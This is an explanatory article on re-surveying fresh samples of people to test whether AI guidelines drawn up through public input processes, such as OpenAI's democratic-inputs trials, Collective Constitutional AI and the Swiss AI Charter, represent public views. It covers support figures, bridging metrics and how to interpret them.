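# Re-surveying new participants to test whether publicly guided AI outputs represent the public

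## What is a fresh-sample approval check?

A fresh-sample approval check is a survey in which people rate a text that they had no hand in producing. The text comes from an attempt to give the public a say in how artificial intelligence behaves. Companies that build chatbots write guidelines on what the system should refuse, when it should send a user to a doctor, or how it should handle political disputes. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its guidelines as the Model Spec. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has published a list of principles that it calls a constitution. Since 2023, several research teams have invited members of the public to contribute to documents of this kind. A public input process is any procedure that turns such contributions into guidelines or statements. The fresh sample is the group of people outside that process who rate the result.

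The check uses outsiders because a public input process consults hundreds of people on behalf of millions, and the resulting text may suit those hundreds better than it suits anyone else. It may also suit the organisers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers cut the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and proposals they judged irrelevant, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity. They kept the statements with the broadest agreement, merged those that overlapped, and rewrote each one as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Several people did the merging independently and settled their differences by consensus. Even so, Huang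 and colleagues list these choices as "researcher degrees of freedom" that could weaken the claim that the text represents the public. They then tested the model they had trained on the resulting constitution, but no new group of citizens voted on the constitution itself.

Contributors can be even further removed from the text when software drafts it. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) had a language model draft principles from comments that people had written for other studies, then ranked the drafts by automatic scores. They warn against reading those scores as support, since the commenters had never seen the principles. They therefore showed the finished texts to 101 survey participants, and they still advise developers to check any such text with the people it concerns before training a model on it.

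Re-surveying the original contributors would be cheaper, but their ratings would mean something different. In *Generative Social Choice* (2023), Fish, Gölz and colleagues point out that their first group had spent a long time thinking through scenarios and writing opinions before rating anything, while their second group had read only a short introduction. Participants may also judge the experience along with the product. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues had 746 people go through three ways of setting a budget for AI safety and rate each for satisfaction and fairness. Their study shows how participants view a process, but it is not an approval check because every rater had taken part.

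### The comparison with held-out data

Statisticians face a similar problem. A model with enough adjustable parts can match the data used to build it almost perfectly, including chance quirks, and then predict badly. The standard remedy is to set some data aside, build the model without them, and measure its errors on the data held back. Drafting guidelines can involve the same kind of fitting. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), by Konya, Schirch and colleagues, describes finding out what bothered the participants who opposed a draft and revising the draft to meet their concerns. Such a revision should please the people whose complaints prompted it, but the only way to learn whether it pleases others is to ask them.

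The comparison with a held-out test set is imperfect because people's views change, while a photograph of a cat remains a photograph of a cat. A low rating may therefore mean that the text never represented the public's views or that those views have since changed. One way to learn whether approval lasts is to wait before surveying new people. *What Should I Do?* (2026), which presents guidelines for software developers who work with AI, reports a survey of an independent sample of developers, taken a year later to see whether the advice had lasted. Most checks on public input have no such gap. Konya and colleagues, for example, completed their whole process, including the final vote, in about two weeks.

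The other difference is that new respondents have to answer the question the organisers chose. A person who thinks chatbots should stay out of medicine can vote against a set of guidelines on medical advice, but cannot use that vote to propose a ban. OpenAI left room for a ban when it asked, in its list of suggested topics for public input, under what conditions, "if any", an AI assistant should be allowed to give medical advice. Konya and colleagues give as their example of a policy question "How should AI assistants handle requests for medical advice?", which presupposes that the assistants will handle them somehow. New respondents can reveal that a text fits its first contributors too closely, but they have no comparable way to correct a question that was too narrow from the start.

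### The OpenAI grants

That list of topics came from the programme that funded the first two sets of trials. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (May 2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding "what rules AI systems should follow". OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates, and reaches a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish a report by 20 October. The results were not binding on OpenAI, which said that progress in the methods mattered more than the specific answers.

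Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. The ten winners included Konya and colleagues, who developed guidelines on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts, and Fish and colleagues, who studied how far a chatbot should adapt to its user.

OpenAI's review of the programme, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), contains several lessons for any later approval check. Many teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than the public at large, and that optimists tended to be more supportive of how AI models behave. Most teams had serious trouble reaching people with poor internet access. The review also describes a tension between finding a text most people can accept and showing the range of their views. In every session that Konya and colleagues ran, a small group held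 that stopping an AI assistant from answering certain questions was wrong no matter what, and the majority outvoted them each time.

OpenAI then set up a Collective Alignment team to continue the work. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports that OpenAI drew changes to the Model Spec from the judgments of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI did not show those people the final proposals. The company wrote that, to be sure of the proposals, it would have to go back and ask people directly about each change and its effects on the model's behaviour. That step would be a fresh-sample approval check if OpenAI asked new people. In March 2026, OpenAI still listed collective alignment among the forms of public feedback it was investing in.

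### From contribution to rating

The medical-advice trial by Konya and colleagues shows the full sequence. The organisers first recruited 250 people for a collective dialogue, an online session in which participants answer open questions and vote on one another's answers. Because nobody could vote on every answer, software estimated the missing votes and picked out the answers with the most agreement across demographic groups. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, turned those answers into draft clauses. A run typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the organisers kept 7 to 15.

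Experts then edited the draft. Doctors noticed that it relied on "trusted sources" without saying which sources those were, and suggested a ranking, with the guidelines of medical societies at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. The ranking became a separate clause. A second group of 250 people read and criticised the revised text, and the organisers revised it again before recruiting the 1,000 people whose votes would count as the result. These respondents learned about the issue and how the policy had come about, and read arguments for and against it, before voting on each clause and on the policy as a whole. Their votes therefore measure what people think after a short briefing, which may differ from what they would tell a pollster without one.

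The recruiters used demographically balanced sampling, which means they chose participants so that the shares of groups such as men and women or young and old came close to those in the census. Balancing corrects only the traits the recruiters balance on, so a sample can have the right share of people over 55 and still contain too many people who like AI.

Two figures usually summarise the votes. Overall support is the share of all respondents who say they support the text, so a person who answers "unsure" lowers it just as an opponent does. Bridging support is the lowest level of support among a set of demographic groups. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 respondents belong to one group and 200 to another, and that 85% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller one support a text. The text then has 79% overall support but only 55% bridging support.

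The lower figure guards against a majority outvoting a minority, but it depends on how the analyst divides people into groups. Konya and colleagues used 19 groups, by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, each with at least 100 members. Even if exactly 75% of every group in the country supported a text, a random sample of 100 from one group could easily show anything from 67% to 83%. The lowest of 19 such figures will tend to fall below 75%, so small groups push bridging support down by chance. Large groups can also hide a minority defined by opinion. If the participants who objected to any restriction on answers were spread evenly over ages and parties, no demographic breakdown would single them out.

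### Guidelines, statements and answers

An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing what respondents were shown. Konya and colleagues showed people guidelines. Supporting a guideline means accepting it as a rule for a system that others will also use, and people can do that even if it doesn't reflect their own opinion. Bell and colleagues allowed for this by asking participants separately which of two constitutions they preferred personally and which they preferred for governing AI across the United States. The distinction made almost no difference, as 41 of the 51 participants chose one constitution for themselves and 40 chose the same one for the country.

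Fish and colleagues used the opinions of a first group to produce a slate, a short list of statements meant to represent the range of views in a population. They then asked new people how well a statement captured their own view. A top rating means that the statement accurately describes that person's view. It cannot be read as an instruction for a chatbot to follow, because a good slate will contain statements that contradict one another.

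The respondents may also see a model answer, which is a language model's reply to a user's prompt. In 2025, OpenAI's participants each ranked four possible replies to a series of prompts and did not have to read the Model Spec. Huang and colleagues paid raters to compare the replies of differently trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the raters did not vote on the principles behind those replies.

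A person can approve of a guideline but dislike an answer that follows it. In an invented example, Marta takes a survey and supports a guideline much like one in the medical policy of Konya and colleagues. It says that for general medical questions, the assistant should not give a diagnosis or treatment advice, but should offer information from scientific research with links to the sources. Marta supports it because she does not want a machine to act as her doctor. The following Sunday night her back hurts, and she asks a chatbot that follows this guideline whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The reply explains that drugs of this type can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, links to three studies, and suggests that she speak to a pharmacist. This follows the guideline, but Marta thinks it is a poor answer because she wanted to know what to do before bed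 and was given three studies to read. She might have been grateful for a reply that opened with the warning and told her how to reach an out-of-hours pharmacist. That reply would have followed the guideline equally well, so her survey vote gave no reason to prefer either one.

Research on how principles apply to actual replies suggests that such cases are common. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) tested principles of the kind used to train chatbots on two collections of paired answers, and found that each principle, on its own, favoured neither answer in more than half of the pairs. Kevin Feng, a member of another grant-winning team, gave an example in OpenAI's talk *Collective Alignment* (2024). A guideline to consider both sides of political controversies becomes unclear when a Canadian user asks how the Green Party's policy on carbon emissions compares with those of three other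 parties.

There is also reason to doubt the vote on the guideline. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on the political scientist Philip Converse's old finding that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. The paper proposes making respondents choose between conflicting principles to see whether their abstract agreement predicts how they judge a concrete case. Marta might have voted differently if the survey had asked her to weigh caution against a usable answer on a Sunday night.

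## How much support did guidelines from collective dialogues win?

In the three trials that Andrew Konya and colleagues ran in 2023, between 75% and 81% of the final voters supported the finished policy. Each trial aimed to represent the US public and followed the same five steps: a first dialogue, a draft, revision by experts, a second dialogue and a final vote. The team had about three months, built its drafting tools on GPT-4, and described these early pilots as a proof of concept in which every step was open to criticism. Konya had co-founded Remesh, the company whose online platform hosted the dialogues.

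The first dialogue had 250 participants for medical advice and 300 each for vaccines and for wars and conflicts. Participants read about AI assistants and the issue, learned about one another's views and experiences, and weighed the trade-offs before suggesting how an assistant should behave. The team tried two formats. In live sessions, a moderator could add questions when a disagreement came up, and after each question participants saw what share of the group agreed with their own answer. In the other format, people took part in their own time, answering a fixed list of questions and voting on earlier participants' answers without seeing the totals.

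### Bridging agreement

To estimate the votes that participants had not cast, Remesh's software combined a language model with a statistical model of how people vote. From the completed set of votes, it calculated what share of each demographic group agreed with each answer. The organisers then ranked the answers by bridging agreement, which is the lowest level of agreement in any group. If a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees with an answer, a₂ the share of the second, and so on up to aₙ, the answer's bridging agreement is

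b = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The same formula gives bridging support for a finished policy, using people's actual votes on the policy instead of predictions about answers.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that this rule can favor statements with much less overall support. A statement that 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans support ranks above one that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans support. They also imagine 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, with each party united around its own positions. If one Democrat and one Republican agree on something else, that statement has 1% support in each party but still outranks a statement that every Democrat and no Republican supports. A high rank therefore does not show that many people agree with an answer, which is one reason to hold a vote at the end.

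Agreeing with one answer also did not rule out agreeing with a conflicting one. In a vaccine dialogue with 273 participants, the organisers asked what an assistant should do when doctors disagree or the public is divided. The software estimated that 55% agreed with giving people all the available information and referring them to the CDC, the US public health agency. It produced the same estimate for avoiding the topic and leaving it to the professionals. If both estimates are right, at least a tenth of the participants agreed with both answers.

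The predictions contain errors. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80% for Remesh's method. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* that when the organisers divide people into many groups, one mistaken prediction of low agreement in a single group is enough to exclude an answer that would have bridged the main divide. By then the team had refined the method in a study of objectives for AI and was using it with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In that work, the organisers added a second ranking, taken from the Community Notes feature on the social network X, to find agreement that does not depend on which side a person usually takes.

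The 2023 report has its own criticism of the minimum, which ignores the size of the groups and lets the least agreeable one decide. As an alternative, Konya and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the groups' levels of agreement. A group that makes up a share s of the population, and in which a share a agrees, gets the weight

w = e^(α(b − a)) × s^β

The number α controls how much extra weight goes to the groups with the lowest support, and β controls how much a group's size counts. In the earlier example, support was 85% among 800 people and 55% among the other 200. With α at 0 and β at 1, each group counts in proportion to its size, and the result is 79%, the same as overall support. With α at 0 and β at ½, the larger group counts only twice as much as the smaller one, and the result falls to 75%. As α grows very large, nearly all the weight moves to the smaller group and the result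 approaches 55%. Konya and colleagues treated the choice between such measures as an open question and used the plain minimum in their trials.

### From answers to clauses

GPT-4 summarised the highest-ranked answers to each question and then turned them into draft clauses. Its instructions included two sample clauses, one of which began "Maintain the highest epistemic standards". The final policy on wars and conflicts has a clause headed "Epistemic transparency". That wording was probably influenced more by the sample clause, or by an expert, than by anything a participant wrote.

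To sort the drafts, the software gave each clause a justification score. It found the participant answer that best supported the clause, and GPT-4 graded how strongly the answer implied the clause, from 0 to 1. The score was that grade multiplied by the answer's bridging agreement. In the team's worked example, the draft clause was that the AI should link to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. In the supporting answer, a participant said that when a user clearly meant to base a health decision on vaccine information, the AI should prioritize reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. GPT-4 graded the implication at 0.8 and the answer's bridging agreement was 0.6, so the score was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

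This does not mean that 48% of people supported the clause, since nobody had voted on it yet. A clause could also score 0.48 by following exactly from an answer with a bridging agreement of 0.48. The score only ranked the drafts, and the organisers chose among them by hand.

The organisers found experts through their personal networks: doctors and medical researchers, specialists in AI policy, United Nations staff, and people who had taken part in earlier bipartisan discussions about vaccines. In the second dialogue, they then collected arguments for and against the revised policy, as well as criticism of it. They assembled the arguments with the most agreement on each side into a short "citizens' statement" to show to the final voters.

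### What the final voters saw

About 1,000 people took part in each final session. After a briefing on the issue and on how the policy was developed, they saw the policy alongside the citizens' statement and voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole. They rated the guidelines without seeing any model answers, such as a reply to a question about chest pain under the medical policy, so the support figures apply to the rules as written.

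The organisers asked people about the policy as a whole both before and after they rated its clauses, and support rose every time. Konya and colleagues took this as basic evidence of deliberation, in which people change their views as they consider an issue. That may be right, since someone unsure about a full page of rules may find little to object to when going through them one at a time. But someone who has just approved ten clauses out of twelve may also feel that rejecting the policy would be inconsistent. The organisers would have needed a second group that answered the overall question twice, without rating the clauses in between, to tell these explanations apart, but they describe none. Their outline of the session puts the vote on the whole policy after the votes on the clauses, so the headline figures are probably the later, higher ones.

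### Support for the three policies

The table gives the results of the final votes, along with what the team spent on recruiting participants for each trial.

| | Medical advice | Wars and conflicts | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 75% | 81% | 78% |
| Bridging support | 70% | 75% | 72% |
| Democrats | 78% | 85% | 87% |
| Independents | 72% | 79% | 76% |
| Republicans | 74% | 77% | 72% |
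| Support for single clauses | 63–81% | 76–94% | 64–95% |
| Recruitment cost | $12,000 | $9,651 | $9,544 |

With about 1,000 voters, random sampling error would shift an overall figure by less than three points in most samples, but bias in who signs up for online surveys can shift it more. The voters were more enthusiastic about AI than the country as a whole, and the team estimated that true support for the medical policy could be up to ten points lower.

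About half of the 25% of people who did not support the medical policy were unsure rather than opposed. The team published the yes, unsure and no votes separately for people with different attitudes to AI, and combining those figures gives about 13% unsure and 12% opposed.

Support for the medical policy was lowest, at 70%, among women, non-religious people, Black respondents, and people with a high-school education or less. Among men it was 80%. Women supported all three policies less than men did, though the gap on wars and conflicts was only three points. Black respondents' support for the vaccine policy was 86%, well above the average and 16 points higher than their support for the medical policy. With somewhat more than 100 people in such a group, part of that difference may be chance, but 16 points is a lot for chance alone. Konya and colleagues don't explain it.

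The team reported bridging support but didn't set a minimum level for it. In a 2024 talk hosted by OpenAI, Teddy Lee of the company's Collective Alignment team described a stricter use of the figure, in which a policy would need a minimum level of support in every demographic group. If a group's support fell short, the organisers would try to find out what its members disliked about the policy.

Medical advice had been an easy test politically. Democrats and Republicans differed by only four points, and independents were the least favourable. When the team presented its first result at OpenAI's September 2023 demo day, with 70% support in the least supportive group, it said that it might have picked an uncontentious issue and would look for the most contentious ones next. On vaccines, which the team chose as a hard case, the gap between the parties widened to 15 points, but 72% of Republicans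 still supported the policy.

That is strong support for rules about vaccines in the United States two years after the pandemic mandates. The policy's content may partly explain it. Under one clause, which 83% supported, the assistant should explain how vaccines that reach the public have met standards of safety and effectiveness. Under another, which 86% supported, it should answer questions about possible harms objectively and with data. Supporters and sceptics of vaccines can each find something to like. No clause settles what the assistant should do when a user states something false about a vaccine, a question on which the parties would probably disagree. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that their process looks for points of consensus and does not directly handle questions that need a decision when no consensus exists.

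In a test that did not involve the voters, the team also had GPT-4 compare every clause with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4 found no conflicts. Depending on the policy, it rated 13% to 27% of the comparisons as consistent and the rest as neutral.

### Popular and unpopular clauses

On vaccines, 94% supported the clause that the assistant should always suggest consulting "an actual medical professional". Only 64% supported the clause that, when doctors have reached no consensus, the assistant should offer evidence from various sources, including journals with different perspectives, and should not claim to have a definitive answer. The same people rated both clauses after reading the same background, so the 30-point gap must come from the clauses.

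Advice to see a doctor is almost no burden to the user, and people can accept it just as easily whether or not they trust chatbots. Voters have more reasons to dislike the clause on conflicting information. People who trust vaccines may worry that a range of perspectives will make weak evidence look respectable, people who distrust vaccines may object to the reliance on medical journals, and anyone may want a straight answer. This explanation is a guess, because the votes did not include reasons. Length alone does not explain the gap, since a long clause on protecting the privacy of people caught up in a war won 94%, while a one-sentence clause on asking users whether they were in a life-threatening emergency won 67%.

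The least popular clause, with 63% support, was the one in the medical policy that inspired the example of Marta. It rules out diagnosis and treatment advice for general questions. OpenAI's review of the grants describes a small group that opposed any restriction on answers. That group probably accounts for some of the missing support, but not all of it, because many other restrictions were popular. On wars and conflicts, 90% wanted the assistant to refuse information on weapons or combat tactics that could help someone commit violence, and 91% wanted it not to produce fake news reports. The medical clause may have won less support because it restricts answers that many voters will want at some point, such as what is causing a rash, while most will never want a chatbot's help with violence or fake news.

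Some voters seem to have objected for the opposite reason, that the policy allowed the assistant too much. Only 65% supported letting it give pre-approved instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR after directing the user to emergency services. A company could therefore be wrong to read the low figures as a demand for fewer restrictions.

The ranking of medical sources, which the team added on the advice of doctors, won 64% support in the medical policy. A nearly identical ranking won 73% in the vaccine policy. The vaccine version opens with an instruction to use trusted, accredited sources, and explains that medical societies base their guidelines on a review of all the research. The explanation may have made no difference, since different people were voting on a different subject, but an unexplained list that puts "doctor's opinions" last could easily puzzle someone who has just been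 told to trust doctors.

A clause saying that the policy should be updated regularly appeared in all three trials. OpenAI's review gives its average support as 85%, but support varied widely by topic, from 92% on wars and conflicts to 88% on vaccines and 74% on medical advice. The medical version calls the policy "a dynamic framework", while the version on wars and conflicts says that the guidelines are incomplete and that changes will be announced openly and promptly. Here too, the wording may have affected support as much as the idea did.

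Support for a whole policy is a poor guide to support for its parts. The medical policy won 75% support as a whole, but six of its eleven clauses won less. On wars and conflicts, eleven of the fifteen clauses won more support than the whole policy. People evidently accepted a policy with parts they disliked, or hesitated over one even though they approved of most of its parts. A developer who wanted to adopt only the rules with broad support would need the votes on each clause.

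### Cost and trust

Each two-week trial collected around 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes. The team paid participants $12 to $15 an hour. The costs in the table cover recruitment but not the organisers' and experts' time. Even so, the process was much cheaper than a citizens' assembly, in which a panel of ordinary people meets to study an issue and make recommendations. Konya and colleagues estimate that an assembly costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

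At the end of every session, the organisers explained the whole process and asked participants whether they would trust it to produce a policy reflecting informed public consensus. Across the three trials, 69% of people in the first dialogues said they would, as did 76% in the second dialogues and 82% of the final voters. These were separate sessions, so the rise does not show individuals growing more trusting. The final voters had seen a finished policy and most had just voted for it, whereas people in the first dialogues were judging a process that had not yet produced anything. Of all participants, 87% found the experience enjoyable or meaningful, and 79% believed the organisers would use their contributions appropriately. About a tenth of the people recruited for each dialogue did not complete it, and anyone who quit because they were annoyed would be missing from these figures.

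OpenAI's review attributes the trust partly to the human steps in the process, such as the experts' work on the AI-generated clauses and the final vote. The trials did not include a version without those steps, so they cannot show how much trust the steps added. Taking part seemed to raise people's opinion of the public. In every session of the first and second dialogues where the organisers asked, a larger share of participants thought the public had useful insights for guiding AI assistants at the end than at the start.

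### Were the final voters new?

The final vote is an approval check only if the voters had taken no part in the earlier dialogues. Konya and colleagues recruited a set of participants for each dialogue through Prolific, a paid-survey website. They add the three sets together to report 1,500 or 1,600 participants per trial, which suggests that they regarded them as different people. The voters were therefore probably all or nearly all new, but the researchers do not say that they barred earlier participants from the final vote.

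A small overlap between the voters and earlier dialogue participants would have barely changed the result. If 50 of the 1,000 voters on medical advice had joined an earlier dialogue, and all 50 had supported the policy, support among the other 950 would have been about 74% instead of 75%.

Konya and colleagues used a different design in their work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. They sent the final statements back to the participants whose views had gone into them, and at least 84% on each side agreed with every joint statement. This was the right group to ask, because the aim was to find out what these particular peacebuilders could say together. Support was higher than for any of the three policies in 2023, but it came from people judging their own common ground, so it doesn't show how other Israelis and Palestinians would have voted.

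## Does approval depend on whether people rate aims, principles or rules?

In the 2023 trials, people voted on rules for an AI assistant, and between 75% and 81% supported each set. In *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024), some of the same researchers instead had members of the public vote on aims for a chatbot answering users' questions about mental health, and support rose to between 96% and 98%. Mental health experts then worked out rules for achieving those aims.

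The researchers call these aims "normative objectives". They include good outcomes to bring about, bad outcomes to avoid, and values to respect along the way. One good outcome was that a user in a high-risk situation avoids impulsive actions. Under a matching rule, the chatbot should not offer unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as "You should just break up with your partner."

### Why separate aims from rules?

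A person's vote on a rule depends on both what they want and what they expect the rule to do. Konya and colleagues give the example of Alice, who compares possible replies to a user in a health crisis. She wants the user to survive, but she has no medical training and may pick a reply that makes survival less likely, in which case her choice would be a poor guide to what she wants.

The researchers express this as a sum. For each aim, take how much the person wants it (w) and how much the person expects the rule to change the chance of achieving it (d). The person's view of the rule is

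w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

Suppose Ana and Ben both want distressed users to get professional help, so w is 1 for each. Ana expects that a rule putting a helpline number at the top of every reply would raise the chance that users get help by ten percentage points. Ben expects that users would feel brushed off, lowering the chance by five points. Ana's total is 0.10 and Ben's is −0.05, so they vote in opposite ways on the rule even though they want the same thing. Konya and colleagues would ask them only about the aim and use experts' predictions instead of theirs.

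This works if people disagree about predictions. But if Ben objects because he thinks adults have a right to talk about their troubles without being sent elsewhere, his aim differs from Ana's, and no expert can settle their disagreement by forecasting what users will do. Konya and colleagues looked for aims that the public shares and left conflicting aims to future work.

### From public aims to a score for each answer

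The team divided questions about mental health into three kinds: requests for information, non-urgent problems, and situations with a high risk of harm. For each kind, around 300 people took part in a collective dialogue, and GPT-4 turned their most widely supported statements into draft objectives. Seven mental health experts revised the drafts in a workshop. Around 300 more people then voted on each objective and on the set as a whole.

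Overall support for the three sets ranged from 96% to 98%, with a margin of error of two points. Bridging support ranged from 92% to 96%. Only 19% of participants were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 52% in a national survey by the Pew Research Center. However, the groups used for bridging support included people with different levels of excitement about AI, and support was at least 92% in every group. A larger share of worried people would therefore have lowered overall support by only a few points, provided they thought like the worried people in the sample.

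The experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score for an objective is the share of experts who expect it to help minus the share who expect it to hurt. If five of seven experts expect a rule to help and one expects it to hurt, its score is 5/7 − 1/7, or about 0.57. A rule's weight is the average of its scores across all the objectives, and the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65.

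To score a model answer, GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, grades how well the answer follows each relevant rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it. With grades g and weights w, the answer's score is

(g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

An answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To test the scores, mental health experts judged how well 65 answers served the objectives. Their average judgments correlated with the scores at 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. An answer that the experts judged positively had a 96% chance of scoring higher than one they judged negatively. Weighting the rules made little difference, since the correlation was still 0.833 when the team counted every rule equally.

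The results are strong for a small test and show that a model applying the rules can approximate expert judgment, but the judges came from the same profession as the people who wrote the rules. The public did not rate any answers, so the test does not show whether the voters would have recognised the high-scoring answers as what they had asked for.

The participants' ranking of the objectives also has no effect on the score, because Konya and colleagues treated every objective as almost fully supported and gave them all equal weight. The ranking could have helped to decide between two objectives that conflict. For non-urgent questions, one objective was that the user should feel validated and reassured, and another was that the user should not come away with a clinically inaccurate picture of mental health. It may not be possible to meet both for a user who is sure of a mistaken self-diagnosis.

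The team also tested its central idea on the experts. Before judging what a rule would achieve, each expert said whether they supported it. Their support correlated weakly and negatively (−0.17) with how useful the rule was for predicting the experts' judgments of answers, while their assessment of its effects correlated weakly and positively (0.23). This fits the claim that liking a rule differs from knowing whether it works. With so few rules, though, both correlations could easily be due to chance.

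### Do aims win more support than rules?

Konya and colleagues compare their 96–98% support with the 76% support for what they describe as a policy on mental health from the 2023 process. They suspect that separating aims from predictions explains the difference, and conclude that people agree on objectives more easily than on policies.

The 2023 report has no separate policy on mental health, but the 76% figure matches one clause of the medical policy that Konya and colleagues published that year. Under that clause, the assistant should respond to a mental health crisis with kindness and empathy, suggest a counsellor, therapist or helpline, and give up-to-date contact details. The comparison is therefore between a whole set of aims and a single rule, and different people rated that rule in a survey about medical advice in general.

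A 20-point gap is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the change from rules to aims is only one possible cause. The topic was narrower in 2024, the briefing was different, and new experts had worked on the text. Some rules from 2023 also had nearly as much support as the aims. For example, 92% of voters supported a very concrete rule that the assistant should disclose its sources on vaccines and include links.

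The team removed unpopular objectives, keeping only those with more than 75% overall support and more than 66% bridging support, thresholds that it calls "somewhat arbitrary". These removals cannot have raised the 96–98% figure because, according to the appendix, people voted on the longer set before the team removed anything.

That vote tested approval of the longer version among people who appear to have been new participants. The team chose the final version's objectives using the second group's votes and reported no later vote on that version by anyone else. Since at least 96% had supported the longer version, a new vote on the final one would probably have given a similar result. Support for individual objectives is less certain, because the team used the same votes to select them and to measure their popularity. With 300 voters, an objective that 72% of the public supports has about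 a one-in-eight chance of passing the 75% threshold by luck.

### The Swiss AI Charter

A survey in Switzerland found similarly high approval for the Swiss AI Charter. The charter was written by the team behind Apertus, a family of open language models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre, to guide the models on controversial subjects (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). The team drew on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism and consensus. Because the charter did not come from a public input process, the survey is not an approval check in the sense used here, but it shows how people respond to principles of this kind.

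The team recruited 163 Swiss residents through Prolific and a university laboratory, and reports using only the answers of the roughly 88% who passed an attention check. That would be about 143 people, but the smallest percentages in the results imply at least 180. Respondents read the full text of the eleven articles in random order and, for each one, answered "to what extent should AI chatbots follow this principle?" on a five-point scale from "Always/definitely yes" to "Always/definitely not".

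Hernández-Cano and colleagues report average agreement of 97.3%, but their figures for the eleven articles average 96.4%. Both averages exclude people who were neutral or unsure. Overall support includes them, and averages 91%. The table shows how many respondents gave the strongest answer and how many gave either of the two favourable ones.

| Article | "Always/definitely yes" | Either form of yes |
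|---|---|---|
| Preventing harm | 91% | 98% |
| Knowledge and reasoning standards | 87% | 97% |
| Response quality | 75% | 93% |
| Resolving value conflicts | 68% | 93% |
| Respectful communication | 70% | 91% |
| Human agency | 70% | 91% |
| Autonomy and personal boundaries | 73% | 91% |
| AI identity and limits | 66% | 89% |
| Professional competence boundaries | 62% | 88% |
| Collective decision-making | 61% | 88% |
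| Long-term orientation and sustainability | 60% | 86% |

Articles with more abstract wording did not always get more approval. The article on long-term orientation, under which the AI should weigh effects on future generations and links between social and ecological systems, is among the most abstract and had the least support. The article on preventing harm had the most support and includes plain instructions, such as to refuse requests that involve violence and to direct people at risk of self-harm to professional help.

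The answer scale probably mattered as well. The article on professional boundaries says that the AI should offer background knowledge in fields such as medicine and law, and leave advice on specific cases to qualified professionals. It resembles the American rule against diagnosis and treatment advice, which only 63% supported. In Switzerland 88% said that chatbots should follow the article, but this includes 26% who chose "Usually/probably yes", an answer that allows for exceptions and that someone who would reject a strict rule could easily give. Only 62% said always or definitely. The two surveys took place in different countries and used different texts, so the similarity between 62% and 63% may be a coincidence.

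Each article also contains three to nine clauses, which respondents could not vote on separately. As with the 2023 policies, respondents who approved an article may still have objected to part of it.

In a second task, respondents ranked the articles by importance and put knowledge and reasoning standards first by a wide margin. The article on resolving value conflicts ranked among the lowest, even though 93% approved of it. That article matters most when the others clash, and people who rate principles one at a time have little reason to think about such clashes.

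Hernández-Cano and colleagues say the results give them confidence that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey shows that respondents found little in the charter to reject, but the team would have needed a baseline, such as a charter written for another country, to show that it captures Swiss values in particular. Many people outside Switzerland would probably also agree that a chatbot should use verified facts and prevent harm. The team says it plans to open the charter to wider participation.

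### Whole constitutions and single principles

Bell and colleagues did use a baseline, and their results show that a high approval rate can be misleading on its own. A language model wrote both constitutions in their study, each with ten principles. For the main constitution, it worked partly from the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot reply to another, and partly from people's general statements about how AI should behave. For the baseline, it inferred principles from people's choices between replies without seeing their reasons.

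The baseline's principles were almost all about style and helpfulness, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The main constitution had some similar principles, but also had others about being impartial and avoiding false or harmful information.

Of the 101 participants, 51 read both constitutions side by side, and about 80% of them preferred the main one. On moral grounding, 43 favoured the main constitution and 2 favoured the baseline. The result was much closer when they judged which constitution a diverse community could reasonably accept: 25 chose the main one, 10 chose the baseline and 16 chose neither. Bell and colleagues leave out the 16 who chose neither and report a 71% win rate, but just under half of the 51 chose the main constitution.

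The other 50 participants each rated six principles one at a time, three from each constitution, without seeing the full constitutions. They rated statements such as "I personally agree with this principle" on a five-point scale. Average agreement was 4.44 for the main constitution's principles and 4.57 for the baseline's, a difference within the margin of error. The main constitution's large lead had disappeared, and the baseline's principles even scored higher on fairness.

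Scores this close to the top of the scale leave little room for differences. Hardly anyone objects to a well-explained answer, and a person who reads that principle alone has no reason to notice that the list it came from contains nothing about false information. The people who compared the constitutions did notice, and accuracy was the most common theme in their explanations, appearing in 19 of the 51 comments on personal preference. Yet when the other group rated principles individually, the accuracy principle ranked only tenth out of twenty.

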